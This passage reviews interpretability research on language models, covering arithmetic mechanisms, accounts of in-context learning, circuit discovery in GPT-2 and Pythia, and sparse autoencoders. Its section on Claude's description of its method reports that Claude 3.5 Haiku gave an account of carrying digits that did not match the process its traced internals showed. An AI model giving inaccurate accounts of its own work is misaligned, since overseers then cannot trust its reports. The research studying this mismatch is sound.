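Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a larger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a simple classifier could identify the last digit from the transformer's activations, while it did no better than chance with the LSTM's. A spike shows that average activations differ between numbers with different last digits, but individual numbers can still be far from their group's average. The case for circles in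 GPT-J and Llama therefore depends on the interventions.

In Llama, the circles don't account for everything either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used questions about months with totals up to 96, and the model got only 36.3% right. They trained it to make its circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular, without training it on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose just one point, to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. So training the circles must also have changed something else, and a description of the circles alone leaves out most of what improved the answers.

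The circles matter less in some other models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that can read sums from text or images. The study found 22 directions in which swapping values between two sums usually swaps the answers. The half of these directions that most resembled waves produced 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

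Directions learned from text also worked only about half as well on images of the same kind of sum. Rotating and rescaling the values raised this to 91%, which suggests that the model's representations of numbers from text and from images differ mostly by a rotation and a change of scale.

### Claude's description of its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They also traced the one-word answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the new wording hadn't made the model switch to carrying.

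Every step in the reply is correct arithmetic, and the reply accurately describes the method children learn at school, or the working of a cash register that adds decimal digits from the right. It only partly describes what Claude does. Claude has a feature that combines the 6 and the 9 to give a total ending in 5, but the traced paths contain no 1 carried from the units to the tens, and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The 9 in 95 comes from an estimate of the whole total.

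Many procedures turn 36 and 59 into 95, so an account of addition can be correct without describing what Claude does. We need interventions to tell which procedure it uses. Suppose we replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "1 plus 2". If Claude carried, the last digit would become 3 and the carry would disappear, giving 83. If it used the two paths, the last digit would also become 3, but the estimate would stay near 92, giving 93.

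The model estimates the total, which is evidence against carrying because the school method doesn't use an estimate. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is weaker evidence, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to find its own way of adding internally, and nothing required the two to agree. The reply is fine as a justification of the answer 95, but the researchers had asked for what Danks would call a realist account, one that describes the steps the system actually took. If Claude had written out the carrying procedure before answering, the same description might well have been accurate, because the model could then have used each written step in the next.

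### Which accounts conflict

The studies used different models, which write numbers in different ways. The last row of the table refers to *The Lookahead Limitation*, in which Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied how models that write one digit at a time handle carries.

| Account | Models | How the model writes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | as one token |
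| Narrow rules | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | as one token |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | as one token |
| Shared adder | Llama 3.1 8B | as one token |
| One-digit lookahead | mainly Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B | digit by digit |

The helix and the narrow rules are easiest to compare because both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the difference between them is in grain, since the helix describes the combined activity of a layer and the rules describe single neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10. Goodfire's clusters show how neurons like these can together calculate a position on a circle.

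Neither description is at a higher level than the other by List's definition. The helix doesn't identify the neurons that carry out the addition, and the list of rules leaves out how strongly each neuron responds, which determines the position on the circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models follow an algorithm, the Clock, while Nikankin and colleagues say that the models use an unordered collection of rules, which is not an algorithm. The disagreement is partly about how closely a system has to match a procedure to count as following it. McClamrock would ask whether the description is close enough over the normal range, and GPT-J gets about one in five sums below 100 wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gets only one in fifty wrong in the same study, so there is a better case for calling it an adder, but the helix for the total fits it least well.

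The two paths in Claude look like a coarser version of the helix. The last-digit path has the same function as the period-10 circle, and the rough-size path has that of the period-100 circle and the line. This may be the same process with fewer units, but the resemblance doesn't show that it is. To test this, researchers would have to try both kinds of intervention on one model, and Claude's weights are not public.

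GPT-J produces the whole number at once, but models that write digit by digit must write the 9 in 95 before the 5, so they have to compute the carry before writing the first digit. An account of how they do this neither supports nor contradicts an account of GPT-J. Likewise, the result from Gemma 4 is evidence against the claim that language models in general add the way the helix account describes, but it doesn't show that the account is wrong about GPT-J.

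### Predicting mistakes

The helix account explains what kind of mistakes GPT-J makes. When the model gives a wrong number, the answer is ten too low in 46% of cases and ten too high in 28%. Two numbers that are ten apart have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle and the line separate them. If the four circles counted equally and we ignored the line, the right answer would score 4, a number ten away 3.81, and a number one away 1.12.

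Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the model was failing to carry. Answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the units added up to more than 10, so they attribute the errors to the later step that turns the total into an answer. They also found a slight bias towards smaller answers, which helps explain why sums of large numbers go wrong more often. But their account doesn't predict which sums will fail.

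The narrow rules do worse at explaining the model's errors. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to apply to the sums a model gets wrong, but on average more did. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower for those sums.

Llama often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" Because it uses the same adder for months and ordinary sums, the researchers could locate many of these mistakes by copying its activations from wrongly answered questions into an ordinary sum. The correct total, such as 30, came out in 63% of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves that conversion step for future work.

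If the two-path account is right, a poor estimate should produce answers that are off by ten but have the right last digit. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern, but Lindsey and colleagues traced a sum that Claude gets right, so their result provides no evidence about Claude's mistakes.

Baeumel and colleagues make the most specific predictions. They propose that a model writing its answer digit by digit uses only the next pair of digits to determine whether there will be a carry. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so there is a carry and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the answer starts with 4 only if the units also produce a carry. A model that uses only the middle digits would have no basis for choosing between 3 and 4. As predicted, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B made most of their mistakes on the first digit when the middle digits added up to 9.

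Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 totals of the middle digits as equally likely. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so with random digits the figure should be about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%, rising to 97.5% and 98.0% with a solved example in the prompt. The rule therefore identifies the difficult sums correctly but somewhat overestimates how often the models fail on them. It does not specify which neurons or features look ahead.

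## Learning from examples given in a prompt

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though the prompt never states a task.

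Researchers have explained how language models learn from examples in a prompt in three main ways. One is that the model predicts as an ideal Bayesian learner would. Another is that its layers carry out a known learning procedure such as gradient descent, which reduces errors through repeated small corrections and is also used to train networks. The third is that attention heads find earlier patterns in the text and copy them.

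### Two procedures for one prediction

Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 flips. A Bayesian learner who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely will give heads a probability of 8/12 on the next flip. The general formula is

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

One way to get this number is to take a weighted average of every possible bias between 0 and 1. All the biases start with the same weight. Each head multiplies a bias's weight by the bias itself, and each tail multiplies it by one minus the bias. After these ten flips, a bias of 0.7 has a weight of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022, and a bias of 0.5 has about 0.0010. The weighted average is 8/12.

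Another way is to keep a single running estimate. It starts at 0.5, and each flip (1 for heads, 0 for tails) corrects it:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (flips so far + 2)

After six heads in nine flips, the estimated probability of heads is 7/11, or 0.636. If the tenth flip is heads, the estimate rises by 0.364/12, or 0.030, to 0.667 (8/12). This update is a form of gradient descent, and also the Rescorla-Wagner rule for a single cause, with a learning rate that shrinks with each flip.

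The two procedures agree after every flip of every possible sequence, so predictions alone can't show which one a system uses. Neither is at a higher level of abstraction, because the running estimate and the number of flips determine all the weights, and vice versa. But an intervention can distinguish them. If we removed every bias below 0.5 from a system that weighs biases, its prediction would rise from 0.67 to 0.70. A system that stores only an estimate and a count has no weights to remove.

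### An ideal learner

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced in-context learning to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call this kind of hidden theme a concept. An ideal learner averages the predictions of every concept, weighting each by its probability given the text so far. With more examples in the prompt, one concept ends up with nearly all the probability.

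Prompts differ from ordinary training text, though, since "Mahatma Gandhi" would rarely come right after "German" in a biography. Xie and colleagues proved that with unlimited examples the ideal learner's top prediction is still the best possible one, as long as each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text exactly.

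The idea was tested by training networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. In one version of the test, with 64 examples in the prompt, a 16-layer transformer got 85% of answers right and an LSTM got 96%. In-context learning failed when the training documents came from only one concept, when they contained random sequences, and when the prompt used a concept absent from the training data. The results support the link between in-context learning and training data, but they don't establish which mechanism inside the network produces it, since two very different designs both learned from examples.

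Later researchers found networks that could handle unseen tasks, and some that lost this ability with more training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both findings with two Bayesian learners. The memorising learner assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training, while the generalising learner assumes that it could be any task of the same general type.

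Suppose the training data came from just two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the memorising learner assigns almost all of its probability to the 60% coin and predicts heads with probability 0.60. The generalising learner predicts 0.67. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the memorising learner still predicts 0.60, but the generalising learner predicts 0.70.

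Instead of coins, Wurgaft and colleagues used urns containing 8 to 16 types of ball. The generalising learner estimates the probability of each type by adding one to its count and dividing by the number of draws plus the number of types. (The paper's formula divides by the number of draws alone, which would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.) They also trained networks on linear regression (predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs) and on a classification task.

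In all three settings, a network's predictions were close to a mixture of the two learners' predictions. Memorising produces smaller errors on the training tasks but requires storing all of them. The formula for the mixture reflects this trade-off:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (error saved by memorising) − (penalty for extra complexity)

N is the number of training steps. The researchers chose γ, α and a third constant inside the penalty to fit the networks' predictions. They estimated complexity by writing a program for each learner and compressing it together with any tables it needed. If the odds are even, the prediction for the coin is halfway between 0.60 and 0.67.

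Early in training the penalty matters most, so the network generalises. As N grows, the benefit of memorising grows, and the network may switch. The switch comes later when there are more tasks to store. The researchers varied the number of tasks from 4 to 4,096 and held back a fifth of the combinations of task number and training time to test the formula. Over many experiments, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for regression and did about as well for urns. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the match was worse for the largest numbers of tasks.

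This is impressive for an account with three constants, but the researchers never examined the networks' weights. Their account predicts what a network will do and gives a reason, but it doesn't describe how the network does it.

### A learning procedure inside the layers

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, did examine the weights. Their prompts typically contained ten pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input. Each prompt used a different linear rule, which the network had to work out from the pairs.

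A small version of the task uses the rule "multiply by 2", the example pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input 3. Gradient descent starts with a multiplier of 0, which gives errors of 2 and 4. Multiplying each error by its input gives 2 and 8, which average 5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the multiplier becomes 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without computing a multiplier. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 and 6, then multiplies each result by the corresponding earlier output. The total is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scaling by 0.2 gives 6. Both calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order, so they agree for any set of pairs. The match is exact only if the layer leaves out softmax, which normally turns results such as 3 and 6 into proportions that add up to 1.

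Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind and found that its predictions almost perfectly matched one step of gradient descent. They recognised that a different algorithm might make the same predictions, so they ran further tests:

- After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the weights they had worked out by hand.
- A network whose weights were the average of the two sets performed just as well.
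- On inputs outside the training range, the network and gradient descent got worse in the same way.
- When the researchers applied the layer repeatedly, its errors fell just as they do over repeated steps of gradient descent.

Together these results are strong evidence about the layer's internal steps, but they cover only small networks and simple regression problems, and the match was weaker in networks with softmax.

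Networks with several layers did better than the same number of steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also adjusts the inputs at each step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argued that transformers instead use a second-order method, which takes into account how quickly the slope of the error changes. In the small example, this means dividing 5 by the average squared input, 2.5, which gives the correct multiplier of 2 without choosing a learning rate. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would reach only 0.5 in its first step. So the idea that layers carry out a learning procedure has held up better than the claim that the procedure is plain gradient descent.

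### Heads that find and copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, a mechanism that also works on ordinary text. The name "Dursleys" appears several times in the opening of *Harry Potter*, and their models split it into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "urs" before, which is "leys", and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. This requires a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it. The same rule works for sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on having memorised the name.

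"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" follows 34 transformers through training. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads appeared. Afterwards the models were better at predicting repeated text but worse when a pattern broke. For example, they did worse on the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

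One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, so some other change, such as layers learning to work together, could have produced both the heads and the improved in-context learning.

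*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that removed induction heads from three language models predicting artificial sequences. Afterward, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it probably has other ways of using context. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

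In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer changes its weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

The mechanism can also change with further training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network first learned to rely on its context, then switched to a strategy that combined context with memorised associations. The two strategies competed, but developing one also seemed to help the other. An explanation that is correct at one stage of training may therefore be wrong later.

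Networks can also learn from context without induction heads, as Wurgaft and colleagues' single-layer urn networks did from the draws. Ordinary attention can do this by averaging. For example, the ten coin flips HHTHHTHHTH include seven heads. An attention head that attended equally to these flips, one stored head and one stored tail would output 8/12, the fraction of heads. An induction head that matched only the latest flip would support heads and tails equally, because three of the six earlier heads were followed by heads and three by tails.

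### What each account claims

The accounts differ on Danks's three dimensions of realism, approximation and optimality:

| Account | What the network must contain | What the account leaves out | Whether the behaviour is supposed to be optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | nothing specific | how a network infers the concept | yes, given enough examples |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | nothing specific | how a network computes and mixes the two predictions | yes, for a learner that favours simple solutions and makes imperfect use of its data |
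| von Oswald and colleagues | attention weights that carry out the correction | language and noisy data | only in the choice of learning rate |
| Olsson and colleagues | pairs of heads that match and copy | other mechanisms in large models | no |

More than one account can be true of the same network. When von Oswald and colleagues presented inputs and outputs as separate tokens, they found evidence that the first layer copied neighbouring tokens together and the second performed a step of gradient descent, which would make copying one part of the learning procedure. If such a procedure gets close enough to the best possible prediction, the Bayesian account is also roughly true.

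A network can follow a known learning procedure without being an ideal learner. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer network, for example, performs a single step of gradient descent. If a rule has ten unknown numbers and the prompt gives ten noise-free pairs, an ideal learner could normally work out the rule exactly, but a single step usually can't.

### What it means to call a model Bayesian

Calling a model Bayesian may mean only that its predictions match those of a Bayesian learner. To support that claim, researchers need to compare the model's predictions with the learner's on many sequences, including new ones. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for several open models. With no flips in the prompt, all of them gave heads a higher probability than tails, and adding flips moved their predictions in roughly the right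 direction. The match was closest when the Bayesian formula gave older flips less weight.

This discount makes the order of the flips matter. If each new flip reduces the weight of everything before it by 10%, the predicted chance of heads is 0.58 after seven heads followed by three tails, but 0.77 after three tails followed by seven heads. The original formula gives 0.67 for both. Discounting makes sense only if the coin's bias might change, as it did in this experiment, where the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Whether the models count as Bayesian therefore depends partly on whether we think their predictions should allow for a changing bias.

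Another test of whether a model is Bayesian works without knowing the model's starting assumptions. When the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a Bayesian might give heads a probability of 8/12 after seeing 7 heads in 10 coin flips. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighting these by 8/12 and 4/12 gives 8/12 again. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that researchers found that year that language models break this rule, and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

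*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared seven language models' predictions with the (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) formula over 100 coin flips. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Some models, mostly small ones, also gave different predictions depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time or all at once, although the formula gives the same result either way. "Roughly Bayesian" therefore describes the direction of these models' updates better than their size. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so current models may do better.

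Someone might instead mean that the model works by Bayesian steps, storing something like a weight for each hypothesis and updating it. To support that claim, researchers would have to find activations inside the network that act as these weights, change them, and check that the predictions change in the way the theory requires, as in the example of removing every bias below 0.5. None of the Bayesian studies described here did this. Gupta and colleagues say explicitly that their claim is about behaviour, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave the mechanism for future work. The tests that von Oswald and colleagues ran on network weights show what such evidence might look like.

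A Bayesian account can also explain why training produced the behaviour. Danks asks for evidence of pressure, which is easy to find here because training directly rewards better predictions. Researchers can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Xie and colleagues did this by removing the variety of concepts, and Wurgaft and colleagues did it by varying the number of tasks and the length of training.

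For small networks, this is the best supported of the three claims, but it depends on what counts as ideal. Some researchers say a network that generalises is not Bayesian, because memorising would fit its training tasks better. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that generalising can be the best choice for a learner that favours simple solutions. Almost any behaviour looks optimal if we add enough constraints, but their account avoids much of this risk because it uses few constants and makes predictions that could have failed.

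### Marr's levels for language models

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that researchers should study language models at all of Marr's levels, using methods cognitive scientists developed for minds they couldn't inspect directly.

At the computational level, researchers can use the training objective, the one thing they know exactly, to predict a model's strengths and errors. Ku and colleagues think comparing a model with an ideal Bayesian learner is useful even if the match is rough, because the differences show what needs explaining at the other levels. The overconfident predictions in *BayesBench* are one such difference.

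Psychologists' experiments can provide evidence at the algorithmic level about models whose weights are secret. When researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of musical notes, the ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave. People's ratings do the same, and a helix fits both sets of ratings well. Models that process images sometimes combine the features of different objects. For example, they may report a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. This suggests that they process several objects at once and represent colour and shape separately.

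The implementational level covers a network's neurons and connections. Ku and colleagues recommend first looking for patterns of activity that carry information, then intervening to check whether the network uses them.

Ku and colleagues place induction heads at the implementational level, but Olsson and colleagues describe them as carrying out a simple algorithm. Both descriptions seem right, since "find the earlier match and copy what followed" is a procedure and a particular pair of heads carries it out. Ku and colleagues caution that the distinction between the algorithmic and implementational levels is less clear in neural networks, so one explanation may include parts of both. Von Oswald and colleagues' account clearly does, because much of the evidence for the algorithm is a match between weights.

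The computational and algorithmic levels can also be hard to separate. Some cognitive scientists ask which procedure would be best for someone with limited time and memory, applying the idea of an optimal solution to the steps themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues do something similar when they build a preference for simple solutions into their ideal learner.

A more serious objection is that a learned system may not have a tidy computational-level account. Ku and colleagues mention that supporters of neural network models of the mind have argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. This argument applies at least as well to language models. Engineers chose addition first and then designed the cash register to do it, whereas training only reduces a model's average error and could produce a patchwork of habits that no single function describes neatly.

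*BayesBench* provides some evidence for this. In one task, a model saw a series of film ratings, inferred what type of viewer had given them, and predicted that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they didn't reliably make better predictions. An ideal learner would base both answers on the same beliefs.

Wurgaft and colleagues' results are the best reply, since a short formula predicted nearly everything their networks did, including their switch from one strategy to another. But they chose tasks where they could calculate the ideal predictions and where two strategies were enough to explain the behaviour. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for the next word of an ordinary conversation, so researchers can't run the same comparison on most of what language models do.

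## Circuits and features in language models at different grains

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers often use this task to study circuits because a simple rule gives the answer: pick the name that has appeared only once. They can describe the circuit that performs the task in terms of attention heads, connections, neurons or features. The choice affects the amount of detail and can also change whether two circuits seem equivalent.

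### A circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what the head sent directly to the output. The replacement was what the head would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Ben went to the store, Carl gave a drink to". If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the head was helping. They then looked for the heads that influenced the helpful ones, and so on. The final circuit had 26 heads, and its main groups carry out three steps:

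1. Some heads respond to the second "John" and mark it as a repeat.
2. Others use this mark to turn the last group's attention away from "John".
3. The last group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues disabled the heads outside it. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes any sign of a repeated name. An average over the original sentences would have kept that sign, because they all repeat a name.

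"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name to complete a sentence, and evaluates it by three standards. A faithful circuit does the task as well as the whole model. GPT-2's average score for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, so a circuit with a lead of 1.78 would keep half of the model's performance. A complete circuit includes every part the model uses for the task, and a minimal one includes no other parts. The 26 heads did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests.

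Some heads copied the name only when the researchers disabled the heads that usually copy it. Disabling one part at a time could therefore hide that part's importance, as it could in the network that played *Space Invaders*. The same problem affected the blocks of ordinary neurons, which the researchers left working while they tested the heads. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them stopped the model from doing the task.

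GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and automatic searches have largely replaced this kind of manual work. Pythia models use a different circuit, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used that difference to check its test for shared algorithms.

### What counts as a part

GPT-2 small has 156 parts if each head and each neuron block counts as one. Wang and colleagues used a finer grain, counting each head separately at each position in the sentence, and their circuit contained 1.1% of the possible head-position pairs. Other researchers use the connections between components as the parts, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also separates the channels within a connection. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches blocks, heads and neurons together instead of choosing one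 grain in advance.

These choices form a partial order. A list of connections determines which components they join, but not the reverse, so the list of components is at a higher level by List's definition. A list of important neurons likewise determines which blocks matter. But neither a list of neurons nor a list of connections between whole components is at a higher level than the other, because each contains information that the other leaves out.

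### Scoring by component or by connection

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, which is copying, each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In an altered version of each prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates what comes next.

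The search considers one connection at a time:

1. Run the model on the normal and altered prompts and store the activations.
2. Replace the value that the connection carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a fixed threshold, leave the connection out of the circuit.
4. Keep that replacement in place and test the next connection.

Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. With three searches per condition in each model, they obtained 75 circuits. They scored each circuit in four ways:

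- Faithfulness is the average difference between the predictions of the circuit and those of the whole model, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two agree exactly.
- Sufficiency is the circuit's accuracy when every other connection carries altered values.
- Necessity is the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's connections carry altered values. It was 0% for 69 circuits and below 0.5% for the rest.
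- Minimality is the proportion of connections in the circuit. In the largest model, this averaged 2.8% of 80,581.

Most of the variation between circuits came from the search itself, although the circuits at first seemed to specialise in common or rare words. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared 38%.

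The score also depends on whether researchers leave individual connections or a component's whole output unaltered. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, but the circuit contains only the connection from A to B. If researchers score by connection, B receives A's normal output, while C and D receive an altered one. If they score by source component, all three receive the normal output because A is in the circuit. Most earlier studies scored circuits roughly by source component.

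The difference is largest for what Makou and colleagues call the universal core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. These are the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

| Circuit | How it is scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full circuit | by connection | 88% |
| universal core | by connection | 12% |
| universal core | by source component | about 97% |

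The core seems to be at least as good as a full circuit when scored by source component, but it fails on most prompts when scored by connection. The high score shows that the core includes the right components, but not that its connections are enough. Scoring by source raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points across the five models. Makou and colleagues compare this increase to causal emergence, but here the coarser description hides what the researchers want to know.

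The full circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same thing. Adding the connections labelled as specific to one band to the core raised the largest model's accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 points on the others. The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, but the gain equals the whole gap between the core and a full circuit, so the figures probably cover all connections outside the core. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap.

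Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. They confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models. In those models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

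That makes "one mechanism" a reasonable reading of the copying results, but the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words got 92% right on more common words, while those found with more common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. When they repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but in four of the five models those found with more common words transferred better.

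### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The problem can be worse in networks small enough to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Many combinations of logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another checks whether only the first or only the second is 1.

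The researchers first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different places in total. This result doesn't rely on the unrestricted translations used in the theorem that a network can implement any algorithm for its function, because the researchers used only groups of neurons.

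Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer readings, although the decrease levelled off after four functions. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

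These counts include some differences that may not matter. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. But the search for readings assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any gate spread over several. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes.

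They also ask whether uniqueness matters. It may not matter if the goal is to control a network, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes can't accept two different algorithms as equally good answers.

Makou and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the problem persists in language models. It does for circuits, since many different sets of connections passed the same tests. It is less clear whether it does for algorithms, because the copying circuits all seemed to rely on induction heads, and different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

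### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers can also build circuits from features. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, called a dictionary. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and collect its activations, x, at one place in the model.
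2. An encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero.
3. A decoder stores a direction for every feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the following objective.

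objective = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every token, and few would be likely to mean anything on their own. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

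The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose the activations for a blue square are two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has the direction (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square". Strengths of 3 and 4 reconstruct the activations exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, "blue square", with the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can reconstruct them exactly with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The objective therefore favours the combined feature, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

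### Features that split

Researchers choose the dictionary's size, which affects the grain of the features. A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features.

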